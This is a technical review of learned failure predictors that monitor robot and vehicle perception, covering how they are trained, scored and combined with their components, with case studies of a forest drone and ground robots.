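# Models That Predict When Robot and Vehicle Perception Will Fail, and Whether Their Errors Are Independent

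## How a failure predictor for perception is built and scored

Perception is the part of a robot's or vehicle's software that turns sensor readings into a description of its surroundings. In an automated car, the description is typically a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with their positions. In a drone, it may be an estimate of how far away each part of the scene is. Planning software then uses the description to pick a path. Perception algorithms make mistakes, and for roughly a decade researchers have trained a second model to predict when. This *failure predictor*, also called an external monitor, estimates how likely the perception algorithm, the *monitored component*, is to fail on the current input. When the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the machine can slow down, switch to another sensor or hand control to a person.

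Roboticists call perception that comes with a learned failure predictor *introspective perception*. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues built such a predictor for a drone, and in *Introspective Perception* (2016) they define the term as "the ability to predict and respond to unreliable operation of the perception module". Its meaning has since narrowed slightly. According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), early systems only had to predict the occurrence of errors, while later ones were also expected to give the probability of error for a particular region of the sensor data.

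A failure predictor, or monitor, can also fail. In a *missed failure*, the perception component fails but the monitor raises no alarm, so the machine keeps acting on a wrong picture of the road. Developers usually build the monitor separately, with its own training data, architecture or sensor, in the hope that inputs causing the component to fail will not also cause the monitor to fail. Whether this works depends a good deal on how they build and score the monitor.

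### What perception outputs, and why its errors are silent

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a typical perception pipeline. A camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) produces an image or a cloud of points. Pre-processing removes noise, a neural network proposes objects, and post-processing cleans up the proposals, for instance by deleting the weaker of two overlapping boxes. The ground robot in *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) instead produces a grid of the floor ahead, with each cell marked free or occupied. The drone of Daftry and colleagues turns camera images into a depth map and a local 3D map, against which its planner scores 78 candidate flight paths, each five metres long.

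Cheng and colleagues list four errors an object detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that does not exist, assigning the wrong class and getting the size wrong. None of these produces an error message. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it still outputs a valid list of objects, and the planner cannot tell that the pedestrian is missing. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls such failures silent for this reason. Its example is a detector that misses a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle but otherwise appears to work well.

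On the road, a monitor can't compare the perception output with the truth, as one can in a laboratory, so it has to infer errors indirectly. It also has to be quick. Cheng and colleagues treat ten frames per second as a realistic rate for a perception module. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres per frame, so an alarm that comes ten frames late leaves 14 metres less for braking.

### The training recipe

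Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, give a current version of the recipe, for camera-based object detectors in cars.

1. Train the component and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. Keser and Knoll took two existing detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and tuned them on driving images first.
2. Run the frozen component on images that played no part in its training.
3. Compare each output with a *reference source*, meaning whatever supplies the correct answer. Here the reference is a set of boxes from human annotators. A detection matches an annotated object of the same class if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover.
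4. Turn the comparison into a *failure label*. The label is 1 if any annotated object in the frame has no match, and 0 otherwise.
5. Train the predictor to output that label from information available at run time. Failures and successes are rarely equal in number, so Keser and Knoll give each failure a weight equal to the ratio of successes to failures.
6. Choose the risk score above which the machine raises an alarm, and measure the result on further images that neither model has trained on.

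The reference source varies most between projects. Human annotation is expensive and sometimes misses objects. Keser and Knoll show images in which the detector found distant vehicles and a bicycle that the annotators had not marked. A better sensor can supply the labels automatically. Daftry and colleagues used a stereo camera pair during data collection, and Rabiee and Biswas used a depth sensor on one robot, which produced about six million labelled image patches from 1.4 km of driving. The predictor needs the sensor only for training, so it can be removed afterwards. The sensor's weaknesses affect the labels, and strong sunlight interfered with the depth sensor outdoors.

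The designer must also decide what counts as a failure. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) count a frame as a failure when its mean average precision, a standard summary of detection quality averaged over object classes, drops below a critical value. Keser and Knoll avoid this measure because the averaging can hide a single missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues count any missed road user as a failure if it is no more than 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. They treat a road user as detected if a detection lies within three metres of it.

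How good a predictor looks depends heavily on how failure is defined, so a failure rate or detection score means little without that definition. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) predicted the failures of a network that maps video to steering angle and speed, using a human driver's actions as the reference. Their definitions of failure ranged from a deviation of 5 degrees or 2 km/h at the strictest to 10 degrees or 5 km/h at the loosest. They then let a human drive a quarter of the time, at the moments the predictor rated most dangerous. Compared with handovers at regular intervals, this improved safety by 19% under the strictest definition and 154% under the loosest. Hecker and colleagues suspect that noise in the recorded driving dominates the strict labels.

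Newcomers are most likely to skip step 2. A neural network fits its own training examples closely, so nearly all of those examples are labeled "success", and a predictor trained on them gets few examples of errors, which may also be atypical. Hecker and colleagues write that a driving model's predictions on its own training set are "too optimistic to reflect the real failures". They split about 150,000 sequences into three equal parts, one for training the driving model, one for training the failure predictor and one for testing both.

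Held-out data, however, may contain too few errors for the predictor to learn from. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), training the predictor on a held-out set of images generally made it worse. The held-out set was small and the classifier accurate, so it yielded no more errors than the training set did. For example, a network that errs on 0.1% of 50,000 training images and 1% of 5,000 held-out images would make 50 errors on each set. A larger held-out set would help the predictor but leave less data for training the perception component. Held-out labels seem to be the right kind but are often too few, which makes automatic labelling by a second sensor attractive. Yatbaz and colleagues do not state whether their detector had already trained on the scenes used to train their monitor, so it is unclear how realistic the monitor's training labels were.

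Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if a random split puts one in the training set and the next in the test set, the test measures memorization. Daftry and colleagues instead kept contiguous sequences together, and Rabiee and Biswas kept whole robot deployments together.

The last step is to choose the threshold above which the system responds to a predicted failure. Daftry and colleagues set it at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that, the drone moved sideways and vertically for three seconds to get better images. The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by comparing the harm from a missed error with the harm from a false alarm, and these harms differ between a drone over a forest and a car on a motorway.

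### What a predictor can read

A failure predictor need not be better at perception than the model it monitors. Daftry and colleagues argue that it may be possible to recognise that an input is difficult even when the correct answer can't be found. For example, it is easy to tell that a photograph is over-exposed. Predictors differ in the evidence of difficulty they receive. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors largely by this evidence, and most designs use one or more of the following.

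- The raw input, such as the camera image. The predictors of Daftry and colleagues and of Rabiee and Biswas work this way. The same design then suits any component, and the alarm can come before the component has finished computing.
- The component's *activations*, the intermediate values a network computes between input and output. Two networks with the same training data can respond differently to a new image, and activations carry that difference. The difficulty is to pick the layer. Keser and Knoll let their predictor weight the layers itself, and for Faster R-CNN it favoured the second of four on one driving dataset and the third on another.
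- The component's outputs, including confidence scores and the behaviour of boxes over time. An object that flickers in and out between frames is suspicious. Outputs are cheap to read but contain less detail.
- The state of the vehicle. The predictor of Hecker and colleagues reads recent speeds and steering angles together with four video frames.
- Another sensor, for example a lidar that checks the geometry of a camera's output. Ferreira and colleagues consider this powerful for locating things and of little use for naming them, since distance measurements cannot settle what kind of object is there. When the second sensor feeds a system that performs the same task, and an alarm sounds if the two answers differ, the result is a *disagreement monitor*.

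Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) survey these options in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* and conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

The confidence score that most neural networks already output is not enough to predict failures. A score belongs to a detection, so an object the detector missed may have none. Networks can also be confidently wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing; for about 4,000 of them, it named a digit with a probability above 0.95. In an experiment by Yatbaz and colleagues, the detector's confidence did worse than chance at ranking failures. They think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score in the frame.

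Confidence scores are still useful. Keser and Knoll trained one predictor on confidence scores only. On the larger of their two datasets, it separated failures from successes slightly better than predictors that use the detector's last layer, and their multi-layer method beat it by less than two points out of 100. Much of the improvement over a raw score seems to come from training on labelled failures.

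A novelty detector, unlike a failure predictor, is trained without failure labels. It learns what normal inputs look like and flags inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that unusual inputs are often harmless and that familiar ones can still produce errors. An object detector trained in summer may handle a snowy street correctly and then miss a half-hidden cyclist on an ordinary one. They recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, and note that several methods that spot unfamiliar images well appear to do worse at finding actual mistakes. A failure predictor's weakness is that it learns from the failures in its training set and has no examples of others.

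### Scoring the alarms

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The *detection rate*, which some papers call coverage or recall, is the share of failures that raise an alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correctly handled inputs that raise one. Lowering the threshold increases both.

Suppose a component fails on 1% of 10,000 frames, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

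| | Component fails | Component succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15%. The monitor is good by the standards of this field, but most of its alarms are false because successes outnumber failures 99 to 1. At ten frames per second, the 10,000 frames last under 17 minutes, so false alarms would average one every two seconds, though in practice they would come in bursts. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

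Published results fall short of that. In the test data of Yatbaz and colleagues, about 15% of frames contain a missed object. Their best monitor has a false alarm rate of 24% when it catches 50% of the failures, 64% when it catches 90%, and 76% when it catches 95%. At the 90% setting, it would raise an alarm on roughly 68% of all frames, and about 20% of those alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm on every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a supplementary signal and advise against using it alone.

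Researchers compare monitors without fixing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yatbaz and colleagues' best monitor scores 0.704, while the detector's own confidence scores 0.436. Because AUROC compares one failure with one success, it does not depend on how rare failures are. It is therefore convenient for comparing monitors on the same data, but a poor guide to how many alarms a driver would get.

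AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a machine runs at only one. With the DETR detector on the smaller dataset, Keser and Knoll's method had the best AUROC, 0.912, but missed 21% of the failures at the threshold they used. A simpler predictor with an AUROC of 0.891 missed 6%. Another threshold might well reverse the order, but as configured, the model with the best AUROC was the wrong choice for someone who wanted few missed failures.

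### Two meanings of independence

Independence can mean two things for a monitor. The first is separate development, meaning the monitor has its own data, architecture or sensor, and perhaps its own engineering team. An auditor can verify this from project records. The second is statistical independence of errors, meaning the monitor errs no more often when the component errs than at other times. Establishing this requires counting errors on data that contains enough failures.

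A failure predictor can be developed more or less separately from the component it monitors. Hecker and colleagues gave their driving model and its failure predictor different data but the same architecture. Daftry and colleagues paired a geometric depth algorithm with a neural network, but both used the same front camera. Ferreira and colleagues see practical advantages in separation, because safety specialists can build the monitor and changing it does not require retraining the component. They also see a drawback in the independence of input monitors, which have no access to the component's internals and so have less information for predicting its particular mistakes. These design choices do not establish whether the errors are statistically independent.

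A useful alarm has to depend on failures, the more strongly the better. If alarms were statistically independent of failures, an alarm would be equally likely on a failure and on a success, so the detection rate would equal the false alarm rate and the AUROC would be 0.5. A monitor that raised its 585 alarms at random over the 10,000 frames would catch about six failures instead of 90. The causes of the monitor's miss, however, should be unrelated to the causes of the component's failure.

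The quantity at stake follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(missed failure) = P(failure) × P(no alarm given failure)

In the example this is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or ten frames in 10,000. The identity holds for every monitor, whether or not the errors are independent. People make mistakes when they replace the last factor with a number that is easier to obtain. For example, a disagreement monitor misses a failure when both systems give the same wrong answer. If each system is wrong on 1% of frames, multiplying the two rates gives one missed failure in 10,000 frames. But if the other system repeats the component's error on 10% of the frames where the component fails, there are ten. For such pairs, researchers measure the *error correlation*, the Pearson correlation between two series that mark each system's wrong answers with a 1 and its right ones with a 0.

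A *common cause* is one condition, such as glare or a rare object, that makes both the component and its monitor fail. Suppose that of the 100 failures in the example, 80 happen in ordinary light and 20 in glare, and that the monitor catches 76 of the first group and 14 of the second. Its detection rate is 90%. On a winter route with low sun, where 20 of every 100 failures happen in ordinary light and 80 in glare, the same monitor catches 19 of the first group and 56 of the second, for a detection rate of 75%. It now misses 25 failures per hundred instead of 10, and glare has probably made failures more frequent as well. A single detection rate therefore applies only to the mix of conditions in which it was measured.

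A failure predictor that shares a camera with the component it monitors can still work when glare spoils the image. In flight, the predictor of Daftry and colleagues correctly flagged over-exposed images from the camera that fed the depth algorithm, presumably because similar images had spoiled depth estimates in training. The more dangerous conditions are those that make the component fail but give the predictor no cue it has learned. Collecting training data separately for the two may not help much in those conditions, because two teams that record on the same kind of road will probably both lack pictures of an overturned truck.

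## A drone that predicts when its depth estimates will fail

Before roboticists took up the idea, fingerprint researchers were predicting failures from the input alone, rating the quality of a scan to estimate whether a matching program would handle it correctly. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) argued that all vision systems should have a check of this kind, and they built a general one called ALERT. Two years later, Daftry and colleagues put a deep-learning version on a drone. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote both papers. The models are long out of date, so this work is now mainly of historical interest.

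### The case for monitoring only the input

ALERT predicts from an image how accurately a particular vision system will process it, without running that system. Zhang and colleagues first ran the system on images with known answers and recorded its accuracy on each. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard method for classifying examples or predicting a number, to predict that accuracy from 14 generic descriptions of the image, such as its colours, textures and line directions. They trained on half of the images and tested on the other half. They used the same 14 descriptions to predict the accuracy of programs that label every pixel with an object class, programs that find the vanishing points of a room, and a program that predicts how memorable people will find a picture.

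They left out the system's own confidence for several reasons. Systems express confidence differently, and some don't express it at all, so an engineer would have to design a new monitor for each one. An input monitor avoids this and can also raise its alarm early. Someone who buys a vision system can also train such a monitor on images from their own surroundings, where the system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

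One objection is that a model able to spot a system's mistakes could have been used to improve the system. Zhang and colleagues reply that many vision systems do not learn from data, and that knowing an answer is wrong often reveals little about the right one. For example, one of their test systems gives each of the 76,800 pixels in a robot's camera image one of eight labels, so a warning that the labelling is poor still leaves an enormous number of alternatives. The reply is weaker for a yes-or-no classifier, because if one answer is known to be wrong, the other must be right. For these classifiers, they say, the monitor can only identify images on which the answer is untrustworthy, such as a black-and-white photograph when the question is whether something is red.

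ALERT predicted failures better than chance, but where a system had its own confidence measure, that measure often did better. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone, so the image must have contained some evidence of difficulty that the system's confidence did not reflect. ALERT helped less with the memorability program, which already used many of the same image descriptions. This is a single case, but it hints that a monitor adds less when it describes the input in the same way as the component it monitors.

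In a further experiment, ALERT did predict failures better than the components' own confidence on most of four datasets. The components were classifiers for visual attributes, such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses, and were tested on categories they had not been trained on. This time ALERT's input was the classifiers' outputs instead of the image, so it had no visual information that they lacked. The gain presumably came from training on their mistakes.

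### Reading the curve of error against withheld images

Zhang and colleagues also introduced the plot that the drone researchers later used. The monitor's scores rank the test images from most to least reliable, and a curve shows the system's average error when only the top-ranked images are kept, for every possible share.

Zhang and colleagues define the horizontal axis as the share of images on which the system gives no answer, as do Daftry and colleagues, but both build the curve from the share on which it does answer. At the right-hand end the system answers on every image, and further left it withholds more answers.

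Suppose a depth estimator is wrong by 1 m on eight of ten images and by 6 m on the other two. The table gives its mean error on the images that each of three monitors keeps. The "partial" monitor ranks one of the bad images last but places the other among the five it rates most reliable.

| Images kept | Perfect monitor | Random monitor, on average | Partial monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
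| 8 of 10 | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |

With the partial monitor, withholding two images helps, but withholding five is no better than discarding images at random, because the missed failure then makes up a fifth of the remaining images. A good curve therefore falls steadily towards the left. Like the AUROC, the curve doesn't show how many failures the monitor misses at the threshold the machine will use.

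Zhang and colleagues added a second score that penalizes mistakes. The system gains one point for a correct answer, loses half a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. They set the standard for "correct" so that 65% of images passed. Always answering then scores 0.475 points per image, and a perfect monitor would raise that to 0.65. How much a real monitor helped depended heavily on the penalty. In one of six applications, ALERT scored better than always or never answering for any penalty between 0.14 and 9 points, but in another only between 0.41 and 0.67. Below that range the system does best by always answering, and above it by never answering. A crash does far more harm than a good frame does good, so a drone that could only answer or refuse might never take off, but a drone can also move and look again.

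### One camera, 78 paths and a stereo pair

Daftry and colleagues used a modified commercial quadrotor that avoided trees with one forward-facing camera. It sent images to a computer on the ground, which estimated depth, chose a path and sent the path back. Because a single camera can't measure distance directly, the depth algorithm compared the brightness of pixels in successive images to work out how the camera had moved, then inferred distance from how far each part of the scene had shifted. This method fails when the camera only rotates, because near and far objects then shift alike. Over-exposed images also make it less reliable. Even ordinary forward flight produces less useful shift than sideways flight.

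To produce the labels, the researchers ran two versions of the software in parallel, one using depth from the single camera and the other using depth from the stereo pair. Each version classified the planner's 78 candidate paths as obstacle-free or not. A frame's label was the fraction of paths on which the two versions agreed, so agreement on 70 paths gave a label of 0.90. Depth errors lowered the label only if they affected the planner by changing how a path was classified.

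The label has weaknesses. A depth map that misses a trunk across three paths still scores 75 out of 78, or 96%, even if the planner picks one of those three. Calling a blocked path clear counts the same as calling a clear path blocked, although only the first mistake leads the drone into a tree. The reference stereo pair also consists of cameras working in the same light. If both depth estimates miss the same thin branch, the frame counts as a success, and the predictor learns to rate similar frames as reliable. The labels can therefore introduce a common cause of error, even if the stereo pair isn't on board in later flights. Later work on ground robots let the predictor keep collecting labels during deployment.

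The predictor consisted of two neural networks patterned on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. One took the current frame as input, and the other took optical flow, a map of how each pixel moved between frames, over several consecutive frames. The second network matters because a single image gives little sign of rotation. A further layer combined the networks' outputs, and a support vector machine turned the result into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less reliable images.

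The researchers had 60,000 labelled images, recorded at several sites in summer and winter. That is few for networks of this size, so they first trained the image network on a large public photo collection and the flow network on about 20,000 video clips of human actions. They then trained on 50,000 of their own images and held out 10,000. They call the held-out images validation data but call the division a training/test split. If they tuned the predictor on the images they tested it on, the results are somewhat better than it would achieve on new images.

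When the score was above 0.5, the drone interrupted its normal flight and started the three-second manoeuvres. The researchers designed these by hand and excluded turns, because rotation was one of the things that degraded the depth estimates.

### What the curves and the flights showed

On the held-back images, the predictor did clearly better than chance, but not perfectly. It also did better than a warning score based on the depth algorithm's own uncertainty, which the researchers calculated by averaging the algorithm's variance for each pixel's depth over the image. Zhang and colleagues had often found the reverse, that the system's own confidence predicted failures better than the input monitor did.

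Daftry and colleagues argue that their predictor did better than the variance score because a measure tied to specific kinds of error cannot cover the full range of failures. A simpler explanation is that the predictor was trained on 50,000 labelled examples, while the variance score used none. Keser and Knoll later succeeded with a predictor trained only on confidence scores, which suggests that a predictor trained on the variance might have narrowed the gap.

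The researchers repeated the test on two other depth estimators: a neural network that predicts depth from a single image, and the regression method that Dey, Shankar and colleagues (2014) used in *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* to fly a quadrotor more than 2 km among trees. The regression method was much less accurate than the main algorithm. Its own variance ranked images only slightly better than chance, but the predictor still worked well.

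The design therefore carries over to other estimators, although the trained weights presumably do not, since the labels come from running one particular estimator. The repeat with two other estimators may be flawed. Daftry (2016) notes in *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles* that both had learned from the project's training data. If the predictor's labels came from the same images, they would contain too few failures.

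For all three estimators, the predictor learned to forecast agreement about paths, but the curves measure its performance by mean depth error in metres, which doesn't always rise when that agreement falls. Daftry and colleagues also report no detection rate or false alarm rate at the 0.5 threshold, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

In flight tests, the drone flew at 1.5 m/s on a light tether, which the researchers say was only there to comply with federal regulations. They measured the average distance it flew before the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. They tested it in sparser woods, with about one tree per 12 by 12 m, and denser woods, with about one per 6 by 6 m (the paper swaps these figures). With the predictor, the drone averaged more than 1,000 m, or about 11 minutes of flight. According to Daftry, the best earlier version of the system, which had no predictor,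 averaged about 580 m. A version that responded to the depth algorithm's own variance also did worse than the one with the predictor. The predictor helped more in the denser woods.

This is fairly good evidence that the alarms helped the drone fly further, but weaker evidence of how much further, because Daftry and colleagues do not give the number of interventions behind the averages.

### Is the predictor's information "orthogonal"?

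Daftry and colleagues conclude that their predictor "captures information orthogonal to the underlying perception system's beliefs". Zhang and colleagues had made nearly the same claim about ALERT, with better evidence, because they had shown that combining ALERT's score with the system's confidence worked better than using either alone. Daftry and colleagues expected a similar gain from such a combination but reported no test of it.

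The predictor beats the variance, but that doesn't establish whether the two miss failures independently. Suppose that out of 100 failures the variance catches 50 and the predictor catches 70. If the 70 include all of the 50, the two together catch 70. If they miss failures independently, they catch 85, because the predictor also finds 70% of the 50 that the variance missed. The error curves could look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one has to count the failures that each score misses and the failures that both miss.

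Even a successful test of this kind would not show whether the conditions that cause errors in the depth estimates also cause errors in the predictor. The depth estimates and the predictor rely on the same camera, and the researchers trained and tested the predictor in similar woodland.

The predictor may miss some failures that begin inside the depth algorithm. Daftry's thesis explains that when the algorithm loses track of the camera's motion, it restarts from random depth values and produces poor maps for the next few frames. The images may look normal by then, so a predictor that reads only images has no direct sign of the restart, although the recent optical flow may give a hint. Ignoring the algorithm's internals makes a predictor more general but deprives it of this information. A later section covers a 2026 comparison that measures what monitors gain from reading a network's internals.

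The flight examples are more encouraging but inconclusive. Besides over-exposed images, the predictor flagged strong rotations between frames and stretches of open ground, which Daftry and colleagues describe as previously unseen. The open ground is the most interesting case because it suggests that the predictor could recognise trouble outside its training data. However, the drone had no reference depth during these flights, so nobody could check whether its depth estimates over open ground were wrong. The researchers also chose the examples because they were interesting, and a handful of flagged images can't show how many bad ones the predictor missed.

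The interventions would have been more informative if Daftry and colleagues had sorted them by cause. In each case, the alarm stayed silent, it came too late or did not help, or the fault lay in planning or control. Without this breakdown, we cannot tell from their data how often the component and the predictor failed together.

### Learning how to respond to an alarm

Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (*Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, 2017) kept the predictor but replaced the hand-designed response with a learned one. The drone could shift left or right at 0.1 m/s for five seconds, or turn 45 degrees left or right. To collect data, the researchers carried the drone through the woods for about 20 km and executed one of these four manoeuvres at each alarm. They trained one support vector machine on the manoeuvres that had ended the alarm and another on those that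 had not. After a new alarm, the drone chose the manoeuvre with the highest ratio of the first model's probability to the second's.

In flight, the learned choice led to recovery 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a random choice. The drone averaged over 1,200 m between interventions in woods with about two trees in every 4 by 4 m area. This was 10–20% further than the same system flew without learned responses (Saxena 2017, *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*).

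The 66% recovery rate only measures how often the alarm stopped, because the same predictor raised the alarm and decided when the drone had recovered. If the predictor wrongly classified the new view as reliable, the drone resumed flying with a bad depth map, and the trial still counted as a success.

The average flight distance of 1,200 m also depends on what counts as an intervention. Saxena and colleagues write that the drone tried another manoeuvre when one failed, and that a person stepped in after three failures in a row. But Saxena's thesis says that the drone landed on the spot after a failed manoeuvre, and that a landing did not count as an intervention. His tally for the learned responses lists 166 alarms, 56 of which did not end in recovery. Under the thesis's rule, that would mean 56 landings in about 6 km of test flights, or roughly one every 100 m, and none would count as interventions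 in the average.

The average is also based on at most about five interventions, given 6 km of flying and 1,200 m between interventions. If they happened independently and at a steady rate, five interventions in 6 km would give a 95% confidence interval of about 500 m to 3,700 m for the true average. That range includes the 580 m averaged by the earlier system without a predictor.

While carrying the drone, Saxena and colleagues recorded 825 alarms in about 20 km, or one every 24 m. The earlier system without a predictor needed a pilot only about every 580 m, so most alarms probably did not precede a crash. They could still have been correct, because a drone can survive a poor depth estimate if no tree is in the way. Without reference depth, the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were correct. They observed that bad lighting set off most of them, but this doesn't show which failures the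 predictor missed.

Saxena points out that an alarm may come too late for any manoeuvre to help. His predictor produced two scores per second, so at 1.5 m/s the drone flew 0.75 m between scores. He therefore trained a second set of models to start a manoeuvre whenever it seemed likely to improve the predictor's score, without waiting for an alarm. With these models the drone averaged 1,318 m between interventions, compared with 1,232 m when responding only to alarms. A simpler version that rarely acted averaged 948 m. The tests covered about 4 km, so each average is based on roughly three or four interventions, too few to rank the methods.

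## Ground robots that learn their vision errors from a second sensor

The drone's predictor gave one score for a whole image. Sadegh Rabiee and Joydeep Biswas, first at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and then at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted a ground robot to predict which part of an image would cause an error, and what kind of error it would be. Between 2019 and 2023 they built a series of predictors that learn from labels the robot produces itself, usually by checking its cameras against a better sensor. The robot carries that sensor only during training, and afterwards the predictor uses only camera images.

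### Labelling image patches with a depth camera

The first system, IVOA, was tested with a small wheeled robot carrying a pair of cameras and a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light. A person drove the robot by joystick, and the software processed the recordings later. IVOA monitored a stereo obstacle detector called JPP-C, which picks a point in the space ahead and calculates where that point should appear in each camera's image. If the two image regions match, the detector infers that something is there.

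To make the labels, Rabiee and Biswas laid a grid of points over the floor in front of the robot. At each point, they used the stereo detector and the depth camera separately to check whether the area within 10 cm was free of obstacles. The procedure compares the results of these obstacle checks rather than routes, although they describe it as comparing plans.

| Depth camera | Stereo detector | Label |
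|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | True negative |
| Free | Obstacle | False positive |
| Obstacle | Free | False negative |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | True positive |

The software then found where each grid point appeared in the left camera's image, cut out a patch around it and attached the label. A false negative can send the robot into an object, while a false positive makes it stop or swerve unnecessarily. The drone's labels had treated these two errors as equal.

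The predictor is a neural network with the same layers as AlexNet. It moves across the left image in steps of 20 pixels and gives each patch of 100 by 100 pixels a probability for each of the four classes. To estimate its uncertainty, it processes every patch 20 times, each time with a random half of the units switched off at two points in the network, and measures how much the outputs vary. If they vary too much, it makes no prediction.

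When the predictor classified every patch, its accuracy averaged over the four classes was about 90%. When it left the most uncertain 30% of patches unclassified, accuracy rose above 96%. But the unclassified share was roughly the same in all four classes, so it included about 30% of the real failures. The robot will miss those failures unless it treats uncertainty as a warning.

Even when the predictor failed to predict an error, it tended to be right about whether an obstacle was there. Suppose the stereo detector misses a box and reports free floor, while the predictor labels the patch a true positive, meaning that the detector will correctly find an obstacle there. The failure prediction is wrong, but a robot that compared the two outputs would catch the mistake. The predictor would then be working as a disagreement monitor. Rabiee and Biswas report no test of this.

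They also trained a separate predictor for a second stereo detector, ELAS, which reconstructs the whole scene. In one example scene, both detectors mistook a reflection on the tiles for a hole in the floor, but only JPP-C missed a blank wall. The predictors were right about both detectors in both cases. A monitor that uses only the image can therefore learn a particular algorithm's weaknesses, at least when they have a visible cause.

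### Weighting landmarks by predicted reliability

A robot also uses its cameras to work out where it is. In visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), the software picks distinctive points in an image, such as corners, and finds them again in later frames. It then solves for the camera and landmark positions that best fit these observations. The reprojection error is the distance between where a point appears in the image and where the current solution puts it. Standard methods assume that these errors follow the same distribution everywhere in the image. That assumption fails for points on the edge of the robot's own shadow, which is sharp and easy to find again but moves.

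Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, trained a network that gives every pixel a cost *c* between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable). The software uses the cost twice. It takes fewer points from parts of the image with a high cost, and it limits how strongly an unreliable point can pull on the solution. The solver penalises small errors by their square and large errors only in proportion to their size. The cost sets where it switches from one to the other:

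δ = 7.82 × (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*)

The switching value is 7.82 for a point with a cost of 0, about 2.6 at a cost of 0.5, and about 0.4 at 0.9. The lower the switching value, the less a badly placed point can shift the estimated position.

The second sensor, a lidar, plays a smaller part here than in IVOA. It provides a separate estimate of the robot's position, and Rabiee and Biswas discard the frames in which that estimate differs too much from the SLAM software's. The labels themselves are the reprojection errors that the SLAM software calculates on recorded drives, and a smoothing method fills in the areas between points.

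This filter removes the frames in which localisation went most wrong. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) argue that the predictor can still learn to anticipate catastrophic failures, because these often build up from small errors, which are common. For example, points on the robot's shadow have large errors even while enough other points keep the position accurate. The predictor learns from those frames to distrust the shadow, which helps later, when the shadow fills most of the view. The argument is convincing for failures of that kind but less so for sudden ones. On EuRoC, a public set of drone recordings, the software lost track in one sequence because of severe motion blur, both with and without the predictor.

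The researchers tested the method on ORB-SLAM, a widely used system that already rejects obvious mismatches. With the predictor, the mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 m to 621 m on a wheeled robot's drives around a campus, and from 313 m to 450 m in simulation. The campus recordings total a little over 7 km, including the training runs, so the campus comparison rests on at most about 20 failures without the predictor and 11 with it. On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings with few difficult scenes, ORB-SLAM never lost track and the predictor made almost no difference.

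In two of the simulated drives, the predictor made tracking failures more frequent. The car was turning fast, and the software rejected points on the asphalt as unreliable but found no others to replace them. The original ORB-SLAM kept those points and continued tracking, with large errors. The predictor may well have been right about the asphalt, but a correct prediction can still lead to a worse outcome if the machine has no better data to use. IV-SLAM also gives no warning when most of an image looks unreliable. It only changes how the software uses the image, so one can't calculate a detection rate for it.

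### Choosing routes by predicted failure

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, by Rabiee, Biswas and three co-authors, uses the predictions to choose a route. The robot's map is a network of places. Each connection between places has a travel time and a probability for each class of failure, and each class has a recovery cost. Catastrophic failures, such as collisions, end the task. Non-catastrophic ones, such as stopping in front of an obstacle that isn't there, require help from a person or a supervisory sensor. The planner picks the route with the lowest expected cost.

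At first the planner assumes that failures are unlikely everywhere. It then revises the probabilities using two kinds of evidence: failures that happen and failures that the camera images suggest. The rule for an image that suggests a failure with probability *p* is

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of *p* − log-odds of the starting probability

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose a connection starts at 1% and an image suggests 50%. The planner's estimate becomes 50%. If the robot passes the same spot again and the image again suggests 50%, the estimate rises to 99%, because the rule treats the two looks as independent evidence. They often aren't. If a harmless poster fools the predictor once, it will probably fool it the next time, and the planner becomes almost certain of a failure that will never happen.

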